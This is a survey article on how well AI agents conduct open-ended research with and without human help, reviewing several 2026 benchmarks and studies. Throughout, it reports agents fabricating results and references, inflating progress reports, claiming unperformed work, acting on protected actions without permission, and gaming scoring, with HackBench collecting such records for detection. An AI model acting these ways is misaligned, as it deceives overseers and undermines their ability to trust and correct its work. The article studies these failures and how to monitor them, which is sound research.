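In the TabPFN paper, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a better alarm, and concluded that no such signal exists. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". The agent then proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions, but Nguyen considered it a near copy of published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on data with real shifts, where guessing scores 0.5.

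Both reviewers saw some value in the work. They were impressed by the literature review and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa was interested in the finding that training a model to imitate the style of harmful answers didn't make it give harmful answers more widely. Nguyen's own experience confirmed that the signals the TabPFN agent had tested don't work, so its negative results were probably correct, but they couldn't support the general conclusion it drew from them.

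### Early decisions and unused resources

The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It tried only one, got some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. It had aimed to show that changing a trait would also affect behaviour it hadn't trained. When an early test found no such effect, it dropped that claim and used its computing power to confirm the negative result on larger models.

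The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It didn't try a fundamentally different approach after that. It based these rejections on small experiments that mostly used artificial data. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas after weak tests left them with their least interesting ones.

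Kirgis and colleagues had seen this problem in trial runs and tried to prevent it by barring the agent from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, unless a subordinate agent judged that it had explored enough. The rule didn't solve the problem, because an agent can wait two days to start writing and still settle on its conclusion in the first few hours. An operator who looked at the Personas run after five hours would have seen that two of the three planned methods were untested. Asking the agent to test them would have taken a minute, though nobody knows whether either would have worked.

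Both agents also used less than half of their model credit, spending $1,130 and $1,235 of $3,000 each, according to R&amp;D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Agents on PaperBench also stopped early, but these agents worked for days first. The researchers suspect that models trained on human writing have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but these agents didn't take that speed into account when planning their work.

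Some instructions had little effect by the end of the runs. NeurIPS allows nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best of the outside reviewing tools, but only one agent used its credit. The researchers attribute this to the length of the runs. The scaffold repeatedly condenses the model's context to make room, and instructions can get lost.

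### Criticism answered with caveats

The agents' internal reviewer never accepted either paper. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and the reviewer gave it a "weak reject" every time. The reviewer also identified many of the right problems. It objected that six failed statistics don't prove that no better signal exists, which was also Nguyen's main criticism, and it criticised the Personas paper's choice of traits, as Africa did.

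The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. This made the papers more accurate but duller, and contributed to the dense, heavily hedged writing that both human reviewers disliked. Kirgis and colleagues think part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The serious flaws were already in the reviews, so an operator would only have needed to pick out the one or two that made the paper unpublishable and tell the agent to start again.

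The outside tools sometimes gave conflicting verdicts, and the agents gave too much weight to the most favourable one. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Zhang and colleagues had used the same tool as the manuscript-only reviewer in their study of 117 AI-written papers. They also tested it on 200 papers written by people. They judged from the text of its reviews that it would have accepted 76% of the papers a leading conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected, so a favourable verdict from it was weak evidence that a paper was good.

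The internal reviewer's record is harder to assess. It rejected two papers that deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they would need some good papers to tell whether this reviewer would accept any.

### What the agents did without help

Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 12 collaborators who knew the scaffold but not the research questions. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. None did, and the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold. In the TabPFN run, for example, four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it.

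The survey respondents were more accurate about research judgement. Ten of the twelve expected the agent to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the authors would give a paper at least a weak accept.

The researchers also read the agents' code and the records of the model's replies, and found no significant gaming of the scoring. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped these when the evidence contradicted them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. It therefore did part of an operator's job of checking results.

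Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to gaming, because it is an easy way to finish a paper. Kirgis and colleagues disagree, since the papers openly reported what the agents had found. The design may also have encouraged agents to settle early, because they had to deliver a paper and couldn't report that they had failed to answer the question.

### How unattended were the runs?

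The runs weren't fully unattended, because the researchers intervened three times. The first intervention dealt with the scaffold bug, in which OpenClaw mishandled the digital signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning and crashed the session. The researchers added code that restarted the session and directed the agent back to its files with a short summary of the error. The session restarted 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. The agent lost some of its context at each restart, which may have contributed to the forgotten instructions, though both runs failed in similar ways despite the difference in restarts.

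Both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a weak reject, along with a list of what they would do with more time. The researchers wanted to see the best work the agents could produce, so they extended the deadline by 24 hours. The Personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method, which failed. After the extension, the researchers asked for a more readable version of each paper because the originals were almost impossible to follow.

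These interventions covered parts of three of the operator's jobs: removing obstacles, deciding when to stop and checking the result. Nobody told the agents which hypothesis to pursue or which experiment to run, so the study is a fair test of whether agents can direct their own research. It is weaker evidence of whether they can finish a project alone, because without the bug fix the runs might have ended with no paper. The extension and the rewrite could hardly have lowered the grades, so fully unattended runs would probably have done no better.

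People had also done a good deal of work beforehand. The researchers made trial runs on the same two questions, studied the logs and added instructions to the scaffold to correct what had gone wrong, but they kept out advice about the specific research questions. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the trial logs. The model had limited success. It made broad changes based on a single example, one of the faults it was supposed to correct.

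### Would other graders or another scaffold have changed the result?

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. That could have made them harsh towards a different approach. Africa's notes give some reason for concern. In a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a real review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had never seen his paper and didn't need to make the same point.

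The people running the study weren't fully independent of it either. One member of the core team co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the core team published by AI as Normal Technology, the idea for shadow evaluations came from co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, where Africa works. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge this could have influenced their design and interpretation.

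Bias still probably doesn't explain the rejections. Any reader, whatever their preferences, can count the pages and see that a few failures don't prove that nothing could work. The AI reviewers, which had no paper of their own to defend, raised the same objections. Blind graders might have given a 3 instead of a 2, but both papers were far from acceptance.

The choice of scaffold is a more serious concern, given how much it changed the scores on other benchmarks. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, reports that some outside experts thought a more tightly controlled scaffold would have fixed part of the problem. When the surveyed collaborators were asked before the runs whether a stronger scaffold could have prevented a failure, three answered yes, eight maybe and one no.

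Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. If the agent stopped with time and money left, a loop restarted it and gave it a new AI review. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up its best candidate, and it had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

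The outcome was similar. The experiments were again too small, the paper made no new contribution, and its figures were badly formatted. This time the agent found and used a real dataset that had shifted over time or between groups. The Opus agents had used such data only for a few final checks. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it was a single run on one question, the researchers spent less time refining the scaffold, and they report no score out of six for the paper.

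More time or computing power alone probably wouldn't have helped much. The agents didn't use the resources they had, and although the original authors had worked for months and used far more GPU time, the agents had to answer only one question from each paper. Higher reasoning effort did help. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and its papers were so poor that the researchers didn't send them to the authors.

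### Whole research projects on a larger scale

Two papers are too few to show how common these failures are. Larger tests use language models instead of expert graders, which makes the grades less reliable but allows many more runs.

MLR-Bench, an early example from 2025, gave agents topics from a collection of 201 workshop themes and tested every stage from the idea to the finished paper. The ideas and the writing were often good, but the benchmark's developers found that the coding agent produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases, even though the prompt banned fake data.

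By 2026, the amount of fabrication depended heavily on which agent wrote the paper. Zhang and colleagues found this by comparing three agents, each of which wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science.

| | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |
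| Planned experiments missing | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Hours of work | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

Codex was the most accurate partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often described its work as a pilot study. Similarly, the papers in the shadow evaluation reported their results openly but had too little evidence to answer the question. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. Zhang and colleagues also reran Codex on eight of the topics with eight H100 graphics cards instead of one older card. Its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of ten, so hardware wasn't the main limit.

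*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where a project goes wrong. It mainly uses one task, based on a published method for decoding movement from brain recordings. Nine systems had up to 72 hours to take the project from a literature review to a finished paper. They had to establish ten specific claims, such as that the new decoder beats every existing one on all three test subjects. Experiments count for 50% of the overall score out of 100, design and planning for 30%, and analysis and writing for 20%. On average the systems scored 60.9 for design, 42.2 for experiments and 45.7 for analysis. The best system, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, scored 70.6 overall.

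In the first set of runs, the systems established 14 of 90 claims according to one AI judge, Claude Opus 5, and 5 according to another, GPT-6 Astra. The success rate is therefore uncertain, but it was low by either count. The systems reported much more success than either judge found. GPT-5.6 Sol had established three claims about 15 minutes into the experiments and never established a fourth, but the number it reported rose from three to eight over the next hour or so. An operator who relied on those reports would have thought the project was nearly finished.

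These results also bear on whether a specialised research scaffold would have helped in the shadow evaluation. With GPT-5.5 as the model, plain Codex scored 45.0, two versions with added research skills scored 43.0 and 39.2, and two scaffolds designed for research scored 37.3 and 21.4. The lowest-scoring scaffold failed at the same stage in both runs, once because a software component was missing and once because it had misidentified the dataset. An operator could probably have fixed the first problem quickly.

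A better plan made much more difference. Jiang and colleagues also ran each stage separately, giving the agent material based on the published paper instead of its own earlier work. At the experimental stage, the agent started from the claims, method and experiment plan of people who had already succeeded.

| System | Experiments, agent's own plan | Experiments, plan from the paper | Overall, agent's own work | Overall, material from the paper |
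|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 83.9 | 57.2 | 73.9 |
| Kimi Code, K3 | 57.9 | 76.8 | 59.5 | 71.7 |

Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluation, gained 31 points on the experiments. This supports the view that the model is better at carrying out a good plan than at making one. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the grading criteria come from the same paper as the plan, so the agent could score lower with an equally valid approach of its own. The gain also measures the value of human work done before the run. Only a study that varies human help during the run could show how much of it an operator would achieve by correcting the agent's plan.

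The newest test covers the physical and computational sciences and includes stronger models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 ideas for follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. The agents received these conditions in advance, unlike in the shadow evaluation. Nine agents attempted all 15 projects with no time limit. They often stopped before finishing, so the researchers relaunched each agent until it judged its work complete, up to five times.

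None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent hadn't done, descriptions that didn't match the code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. The researchers also found that agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely backtracked far enough and reduced the scope of the task on their own initiative, much as in the shadow evaluation.

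*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same papers, explains that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times, including those it had written, and that a paper passed the integrity check only if it satisfied every item that counted. An agent that satisfied each item of a 20-item check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 36% of the time. A paper could therefore fail for anything from one careless description to an invented experiment.

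This may explain an apparent contradiction between the two studies. Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming by the same model. They were looking for hidden or misrepresented work that made a conclusion more attractive, and the coordinating agent in their scaffold had instructions to verify its subordinates' results. Careless errors could still get through. Nguyen noticed that the TabPFN paper described one method for triggering the alarm in the main text and a completely different one in the appendix. The paper could well have failed the stricter integrity check because of that mistake.

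## The same agents with and without human help

Three studies from 2026 ran the same agent with and without help, a comparison missing from the benchmarks covered so far. Help usually raised the average score, by a few points to more than fifty. The help came from people in only one study, from a language model playing the person in another, and from interventions the researchers scripted in advance in the third. It also often contained information that the unattended agent had no way to find, so part of the gain came from that information and did not require anyone to watch the run.

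### A person played by a language model

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 397 tasks, varying the amount of human involvement. Of these tasks, 115 are in coding, 30 are in research, and the rest are in customer service and bargaining. The research tasks end in a written proposal, so they test how well an agent plans a study but not whether it can carry one out.

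The benchmark uses a scale with five levels of human involvement, of which the researchers tested three.

| Level | Who does what | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| A1, full automation | The agent works alone | Yes |
| A2, minimal input | The agent asks for input only at key points | No |
| A3, equal partnership | The agent and the person work together, back and forth | Yes |
| A4, agent-assisted | The person leads and the agent assists | Yes |
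| A5, human-driven | The person is involved throughout and the agent helps on request | No |

The experiments were narrower than these descriptions suggest. At A1, the agent has no tool for contacting anyone. At A3, it can ask a question, request feedback on a draft or ask for permission to act, and the person described as an "equal partner" mostly just responds. At A4, the person also sends one prepared message at a fixed point, and the agent is instructed to give such messages high priority.

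GPT-4.1 played this person in the main experiments. It also graded the results and was one of the five models tested as agents. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved.

| Agent's model | Research, alone (A1) | Research, with simulated person (A3) | Coding, alone (A1) | Coding, with simulated person (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 66.7% | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.7% | 40.0% | 36.5% | 44.3% |
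| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

GPT-4.1 solved 4 of the 30 research tasks alone and 20 with the simulated person's help. The reported rates imply that with help it solved 17 tasks it had failed alone and failed one it had solved alone, a difference far too large to be chance.

However, the gain depends heavily on how Wu and colleagues built the tasks. They adapted tasks from existing benchmarks, giving each simulated person a role, private information and rules for revealing it. The role template includes the conditions the person expects a good result to meet. In 221 of the 397 tasks, the main reason for involving a person is that they know a missing fact or an unstated requirement. Wu and colleagues also used a panel of language models to check that each task depended meaningfully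 on human participation.

Suppose a proposal must fit a small laboratory's budget, but only the person knows this. An agent that can't ask will meet the requirement only by luck, however well it plans. Its failure would show that the instructions were incomplete, which a fuller prompt would have fixed without anyone watching the run.

Wu and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing all three levels only on coding and research, because the agent knows the goal of those tasks from the start. In customer service, the customer holds much of the essential information. But even in coding and research, the agent may not know every condition for meeting the goal, so the 53-point gain is probably much larger than the gain an operator would bring to a fully specified task.

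Not every agent made use of the help. Claude Sonnet 4 doubled its score on coding but solved no research tasks in either condition. It delivered a proposal in 87% of the research tasks at A3, but the simulated person contributed only 11% of the steps, the lowest share for any agent on any group of tasks. The researchers conclude that the agent finished too early without consulting the person. Someone who only answers questions can't prevent this, but an operator reading the draft could have told the agent to continue. On coding, the person contributed 41% of the steps for Llama 3.1 8B, but the model was too weak to turn the advice into working code.

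An agent's average can also stay the same while its results on individual tasks change a lot. DeepSeek-V3 solved six research tasks alone and six with the simulated person. Its reported rescue rate of 25% means that, with help, it solved six of the 24 tasks it had failed alone, so it must have failed all six it had solved alone. Help may have distracted it on some of those tasks. But each agent had only one attempt per task at each level of help, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the change.

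### When the person speaks first

Wu and colleagues tested A4 with GPT-4.1 on coding and research tasks. The unprompted message raised the score from 52.2% to 63.5% on coding, but only from 66.7% to 70.0% on research. Across both kinds of task, the agent at A4 solved 27 tasks that it had failed at A3 and failed 13 that it had solved at A3.

With the message, 19 coding tasks changed from failure to success and six from success to failure. If the message had made no difference, so that each change was equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur only about 1.5% of the time. Among research tasks, eight changed to success and seven to failure, which is no evidence that the message helped.

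A language model then examined the 13 lost tasks. It attributed seven losses to messages that came too early and six to messages that were redundant or distracting. Most of the early messages were in research, where the prepared text may have steered the agent before it had explored the problem. But the model didn't put any loss down to an unrelated mistake by the agent, which is suspicious given how much results can vary between runs. Repeating the A3 runs would have shown how many of the 13 tasks the agent sometimes fails anyway.

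The simulated person's personality also affected results. The researchers gave the person three different personalities in each field while keeping their knowledge and authority the same. On research, these were a sceptic who demands evidence, a hurried person who wants a synthesis, and an authoritative expert. GPT-4.1's success rate differed by 33 points between the best and worst personalities. That is more than half of the 53-point gain from having the person available, so no single figure describes the value of human help.

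The gain also depended on which model simulated the person. On a sample of 60 tasks, ten from each field, GPT-4.1 solved 15.0% alone. With help, it solved 26.7% when GPT-4.1 also simulated the person, and up to 40.0% when one of three other models did. GPT-4.1 gave the smallest gain of the four, so on this sample, using it to simulate the person in the main experiments didn't inflate the gain. The test can't show whether a real person would help more or less than a simulated one. Real people forget things, misread drafts and sometimes give bad advice, but they can also notice problems that a simulated person's instructions don't mention.

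### Seven schedules of scripted help

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared seven schedules for giving agents human help. Their scaffold takes a research idea through 23 fixed stages, from defining the topic to checking the finished paper's references. They ran it on ten small machine-learning topics, such as which method of cross-validation (testing a model on parts of the data left out of its training) works best with little data.

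The researchers scripted the expert's interventions and inserted them at set stages; no live person took part. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of the valid papers, but the last column below counts accepted papers out of all ten topics.

| Mode | Where help arrives | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, of ten topics |
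|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six stages named above | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
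| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot's papers scored more than three points higher than those written without help and about two points higher than those from Step-by-Step. The differences are almost the same on topics for which both modes produced a valid paper, so CoPilot's lead isn't explained by a failure to produce valid papers on the hard topics. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few interventions at important decisions consistently beat both full automation and constant oversight.

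The comparison with constant oversight is weaker than it looks, because most of the interventions in Step-by-Step were bare approvals. A supervisor who checked all 23 stages would presumably comment when something was wrong. The approvals seem to have achieved little. The researchers inspected 20 papers from Full-Auto and Step-by-Step, and in every one the document's code placed the abstract before the title. Anyone who had really reviewed the last few stages would have had a good chance of noticing this.

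Liu and colleagues suggest that the approvals added noise but no information. That could be true, since each approval gives the model more text to process, and Brilliantov and colleagues found that automatic messages about elapsed time lowered their agent's medal rate. But the results show only that specific advice at six stages helped more than approval at all 23, not that an attentive expert should skip the other 17.

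The number of interventions is also unclear. The paper's table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot can also pause for guidance when the system is uncertain, which may explain some of the difference. If 19 is correct, CoPilot's help was not especially sparse.

Ten topics are too few to rank most of the modes. CoPilot had seven accepted papers and Step-by-Step had five. If the two modes were equally good, CoPilot would still lead by at least two papers about a third of the time. Its lead over Full-Auto, seven to two, is harder to attribute to chance. The average scores separate CoPilot from the other modes more clearly, but they leave out topics for which a mode produced no valid paper. CoPilot failed on two topics, while Gate-Only and Step-by-Step failed on none.

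Post-Experiment produced six valid papers and Full-Auto eight, but at least part of this difference is probably chance. The two modes work the same way until the analysis stage, and late help can hardly have damaged experiments that had already finished. Most invalid runs across the seven modes failed because the experiments had produced no usable measurements, which happens before the first late intervention or around the same time.

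### What the advice changed

The early and late help in CoPilot seem to solve different problems. On one topic, early advice cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to a manageable 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. Late advice made sure that the paper's claims matched its measurements. Early help alone raised the average score by only 0.25 points and late help alone by 1.05, but the two together raised it by 3.24. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a paper can overstate the results of a sound experiment, and careful writing can't replace missing evidence. Their explanation is plausible, but with so few papers the size of the combined effect is very uncertain.

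On the cross-validation topic, the Full-Auto agent planned eight strategies, and all eight gave identical results with zero error. An automatic check warned that the conditions were indistinguishable, but the run continued and produced a complete paper, which scored 4.0. Another check, designed to catch invented numbers, passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements.

In CoPilot, the scripted advice was to verify that the strategies gave different results, keep the slowest one within the time limit, and avoid claims about measurements missing from the logs. The agent then compared nine approaches with distinguishable results and scored 8.0. This is a convincing example of an operator checking results, but the advice closely matches the fault in the unattended run. The researchers don't say when they wrote it. If they wrote it after seeing that run, they had hindsight that a live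 operator wouldn't have had.

The human help may also have affected the scoring itself. In this example, the scores come from the scaffold's own quality check at stage 20, which is one of the stages where CoPilot receives advice. If the other papers' scores come from the same check, CoPilot's results may have improved partly because the advice influenced the grader or helped the agent write what the grader scores highly.

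In a separate test on 25 topics, two outside AI reviewers scored only the experiments and their analysis. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596. Better analysis of the results accounted for nearly four-fifths of this difference. The scores for the success of the experiments were close, at 0.578 for CoPilot and 0.562 for Full-Auto. The advice therefore helped here too, but the benefit looks much smaller than in the scores for complete papers.

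Liu and colleagues also tested rerunning the agent instead of helping it. For each of the same ten topics, they ran Full-Auto three times and kept the best-scoring result. The average score rose to 5.62, about halfway from the single-run score to CoPilot's, but the number of accepted papers rose only from two to three. A run costs between $3 and $15 in model fees, so two extra runs may be cheaper than an expert's time. As with pass@k on MLE-bench, the benefit depends on reliably recognising the best attempt.

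### Real people helping an agent build a benchmark

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, had people direct an agent in creating a benchmark for other research agents. This work is open-ended because the agent has to decide what is worth measuring, find source material, write the tasks and build a grader.

The agent, which ran on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, produced ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds. After each round, other models tried to solve the tasks. The aim was a harder benchmark, which would lower these models' scores, but broken or impossible tasks also lower scores. Five AI judges therefore checked each version for problems such as incorrect answers or requirements that nobody could meet. Only a version that passed all five checks could become the final benchmark.

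The researchers varied how much direction the agent received before it began:

- With no feedback, the agent had only general rules and chose its own subject.
- With coarse feedback, a person stated in one sentence what the benchmark should measure.
- With detailed feedback, a person wrote a full specification and selected the source material.

One of the benchmarks tests whether an AI model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism of a paper. The table shows the solvers' scores on the final version of this benchmark. The agent did not use Nemotron or Claude Opus 5 when revising the tasks, so their scores show whether the tasks were hard in general or only for the models it did use.

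| Solver | No feedback (subject chosen by the agent) | One sentence | Detailed specification and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | 84 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction made little difference to the scores of three of the four solvers, but detailed direction roughly halved those of Muse Spark and Nemotron. In the second benchmark, a model must propose research ideas that earlier studies haven't shown to be dead ends. Nemotron's score on it fell from 75.4 under one sentence of direction to 52 under detailed direction, while Opus 5's fell only from 90.7 to 84.4. Detailed direction therefore produced a benchmark that was hard for smaller models but still fairly easy for a strong one.

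The column without feedback is a poor baseline. It comes from a single run, and the agent chose a different subject, which could explain some of the difference. The other two columns share a subject and are easier to compare, but the comparison measures the effect of preparation rather than help during the run. The detailed version gave the agent a curated set of sources as well as written instructions. Li and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the sources, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the instructions.

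### One run split in two

In another experiment, Li and colleagues did vary human help during the run. Starting from a detailed specification and sources, the agent was building a benchmark of faulty training programs that run without error messages but produce worse models. After five rounds, Muse Spark still scored above 92 on the benchmark, and the agent's revisions no longer seemed to help.

The researchers then copied the run and let the agent continue alone in one copy. In the other, a person told the agent to make the tasks last several hours, to use complete files from the source material instead of excerpts, and to test whether the repaired program behaves correctly instead of relying on a fixed checker. None of these instructions changed what the benchmark was meant to measure.

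| Solver | Continued alone | Continued with three instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 | 23.9 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 | 31.4 |
| Nemotron | 83.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 |

This is the cleanest measurement in the three studies. Both copies had the same model, scaffold, sources and first five rounds, so the difference comes from the instructions or from chance in the later rounds. The help identified weaknesses in the design, as an operator would when choosing the next step. The agent could have found these weaknesses in its own files, so the help didn't reveal a hidden answer.

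This comparison still covers only one pair of runs. The researchers also intervened in a run that had stalled, where advice had the most room to help. An agent that was still improving might have gained less, or the interruption might have set it back. Splitting many runs at random points, then continuing each with and without help, would show how much help improves results on average. Doing the same only for stalled runs would show whether an operator can wait until an agent stalls before helping.

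### Which of the operator's jobs the help covered

The interventions in these studies cover some of the operator's five jobs much better than others.

| Job | What the real, scripted or simulated person did |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | Told the agent to build longer tasks from complete files; cut an experiment from 240 combinations to 60 |
| Removing obstacles | Supplied missing facts; gave permission for protected actions |
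| Checking results | Asked whether the compared methods gave different results; kept claims within the logged measurements |
| Deciding when to stop | Not varied separately in any of the studies |
| Picking the final answer | Not varied separately in any of the studies |

The largest gains came from supplying missing information and correcting the plan. A person sometimes has to help remove an obstacle because the agent lacks the authority to act. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a set of HAS-Bench tasks that include protected actions, such as changing a customer's booking. It never acted without approval when it could request permission, but did so in about half of the tasks when it could ask questions or receive feedback but not request permission.

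Wu and colleagues sorted their tasks into six groups by why a person was needed. In five groups, allowing only the most suitable kind of help worked better than allowing questions, feedback and permission together, though some of the differences were small. For tasks that needed repeated checking, feedback alone fixed 31% of the failures, while all three together fixed 24%. Questions worked best for uncovering unstated requirements, presumably because it takes less effort to learn about a requirement before doing the work than after.

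The last two jobs, deciding when to stop and choosing the final answer, remain almost unmeasured. AutoResearchClaw follows a fixed sequence of stages. The benchmark-building agent always had ten rounds, and then a rule picked the final version. The deadline extension in the test on unpublished NeurIPS papers also had no comparison runs. Both jobs matter, because agents lost points on several of the benchmarks covered earlier by stopping early and choosing the wrong answer.

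### Language models as substitutes for the operator

Some of the operator's jobs may not need a person. The five judges in the benchmark-building study checked results after every round and caught faults that the scores alone would not have shown. In one case, files meant to contain neutral evidence revealed the answers. In another, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university's home page. The judges also rejected a version with the lowest score of its run so far because it failed the feasibility check. Without the judges, the agent would have built its next version on that one.

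These judges ran on the same model as the agent, so they may share its blind spots. Both copies in the split run had the judges, but the copy that also had human instructions produced a much harder benchmark. The judges could reject a bad version, but their criticism didn't lead the agent to the changes the person suggested.

In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) use reviewing agents to influence the research plan. They describe a problem they call strategy lock-in, where an agent chooses an approach early and spends the rest of its budget adjusting details. Their scaffold gives different approaches to separate agents, and reviewers compare the evidence from all of them. A main agent then decides whether to continue an approach, verify it, or try something else. The scaffold also restricts how agents run experiments, to stop them from changing the scoring or substituting another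 model.

Du and colleagues tested RSI-Master on PostTrainBench's seven tests, using one base model, with Kimi K3 directing the work in every scaffold. RSI-Master averaged 54.5%, against 46.5% for the next-best scaffold and 43.7% for Claude Code. The base model scored 28.1% and its official version 66.5%. These are unweighted averages, so they aren't comparable with PostTrainBench's own scores. The reviewers were tested together with the restrictions and the parallel exploration, so the results don't show how much the reviewers contributed. But they do suggest that a better scaffold can recover some of the performance an agent loses when nobody tells it to change direction.

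Catching an agent that games the scoring is harder to automate. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues also present HackBench, a collection of 169 records of agents gaming machine-learning tasks. The agents cheated on their own in 41 of the records, and the researchers inserted the cheating afterwards in the other 128. A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which games the scoring. Language models had to read the whole record and identify the offending commands.

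Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.65 out of 1. Every record contains cheating, so the test can't measure how often these models would accuse an honest agent. An operator would also struggle to read a million characters, but could check the work as it happened and ask the agent to explain a suspicious step.

Expert knowledge can matter more than time when people check agents' work. Li and colleagues cite METR's experience with a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Some agents froze part of the model or stopped training once it reached the target. METR needed the person who maintains the contest to decide which of the agents' improvements were legitimate.

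### Why the gains can't be averaged

These studies can't be combined into one figure for what an agent loses by working alone, because their scores measure different things. HAS-Bench counts solved tasks, AutoResearchClaw scores papers out of ten, and the benchmark-building study measures how badly other models do on the tasks the agent builds. A gain of 53 percentage points on HAS-Bench therefore can't be converted into a gain on either of the other two measures.

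The studies also used different models. HAS-Bench used models that are now well behind the best, AutoResearchClaw used GPT-5.3 Codex, and the benchmark-building study used Muse Spark 1.1. A stronger model may need less help, but it may also make better use of good advice. In HAS-Bench, the weakest model gained almost nothing from help, and GPT-4.1 gained more on research than GPT-4.1 mini did. Nobody has repeated one of these experiments with several generations of models, so we don't know whether help becomes more or less useful as models improve.

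The biggest difficulty is that help can leak part of the answer. The simulated person in HAS-Bench knows the acceptance criteria, AutoResearchClaw's scripted advice named the fault that ruined an unattended run, and the most detailed direction for building a benchmark came with hand-picked sources. Measuring the effect of the operator's presence would require another set of unattended runs in which the agent gets the same information at the start.

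Those runs would separate the effect of the person's information from the effect of having someone respond during the work. Suppose an agent scores 20 alone and 65 with a person who answers its questions. If it scores 60 alone when the prompt contains everything the person knew, the information accounts for 40 of the 45 points gained and the person's responses during the work account for the other five. If it scores 30 with the fuller prompt, those responses account for 35 points. The published results for HAS-Bench and AutoResearchClaw are compatible with either case.

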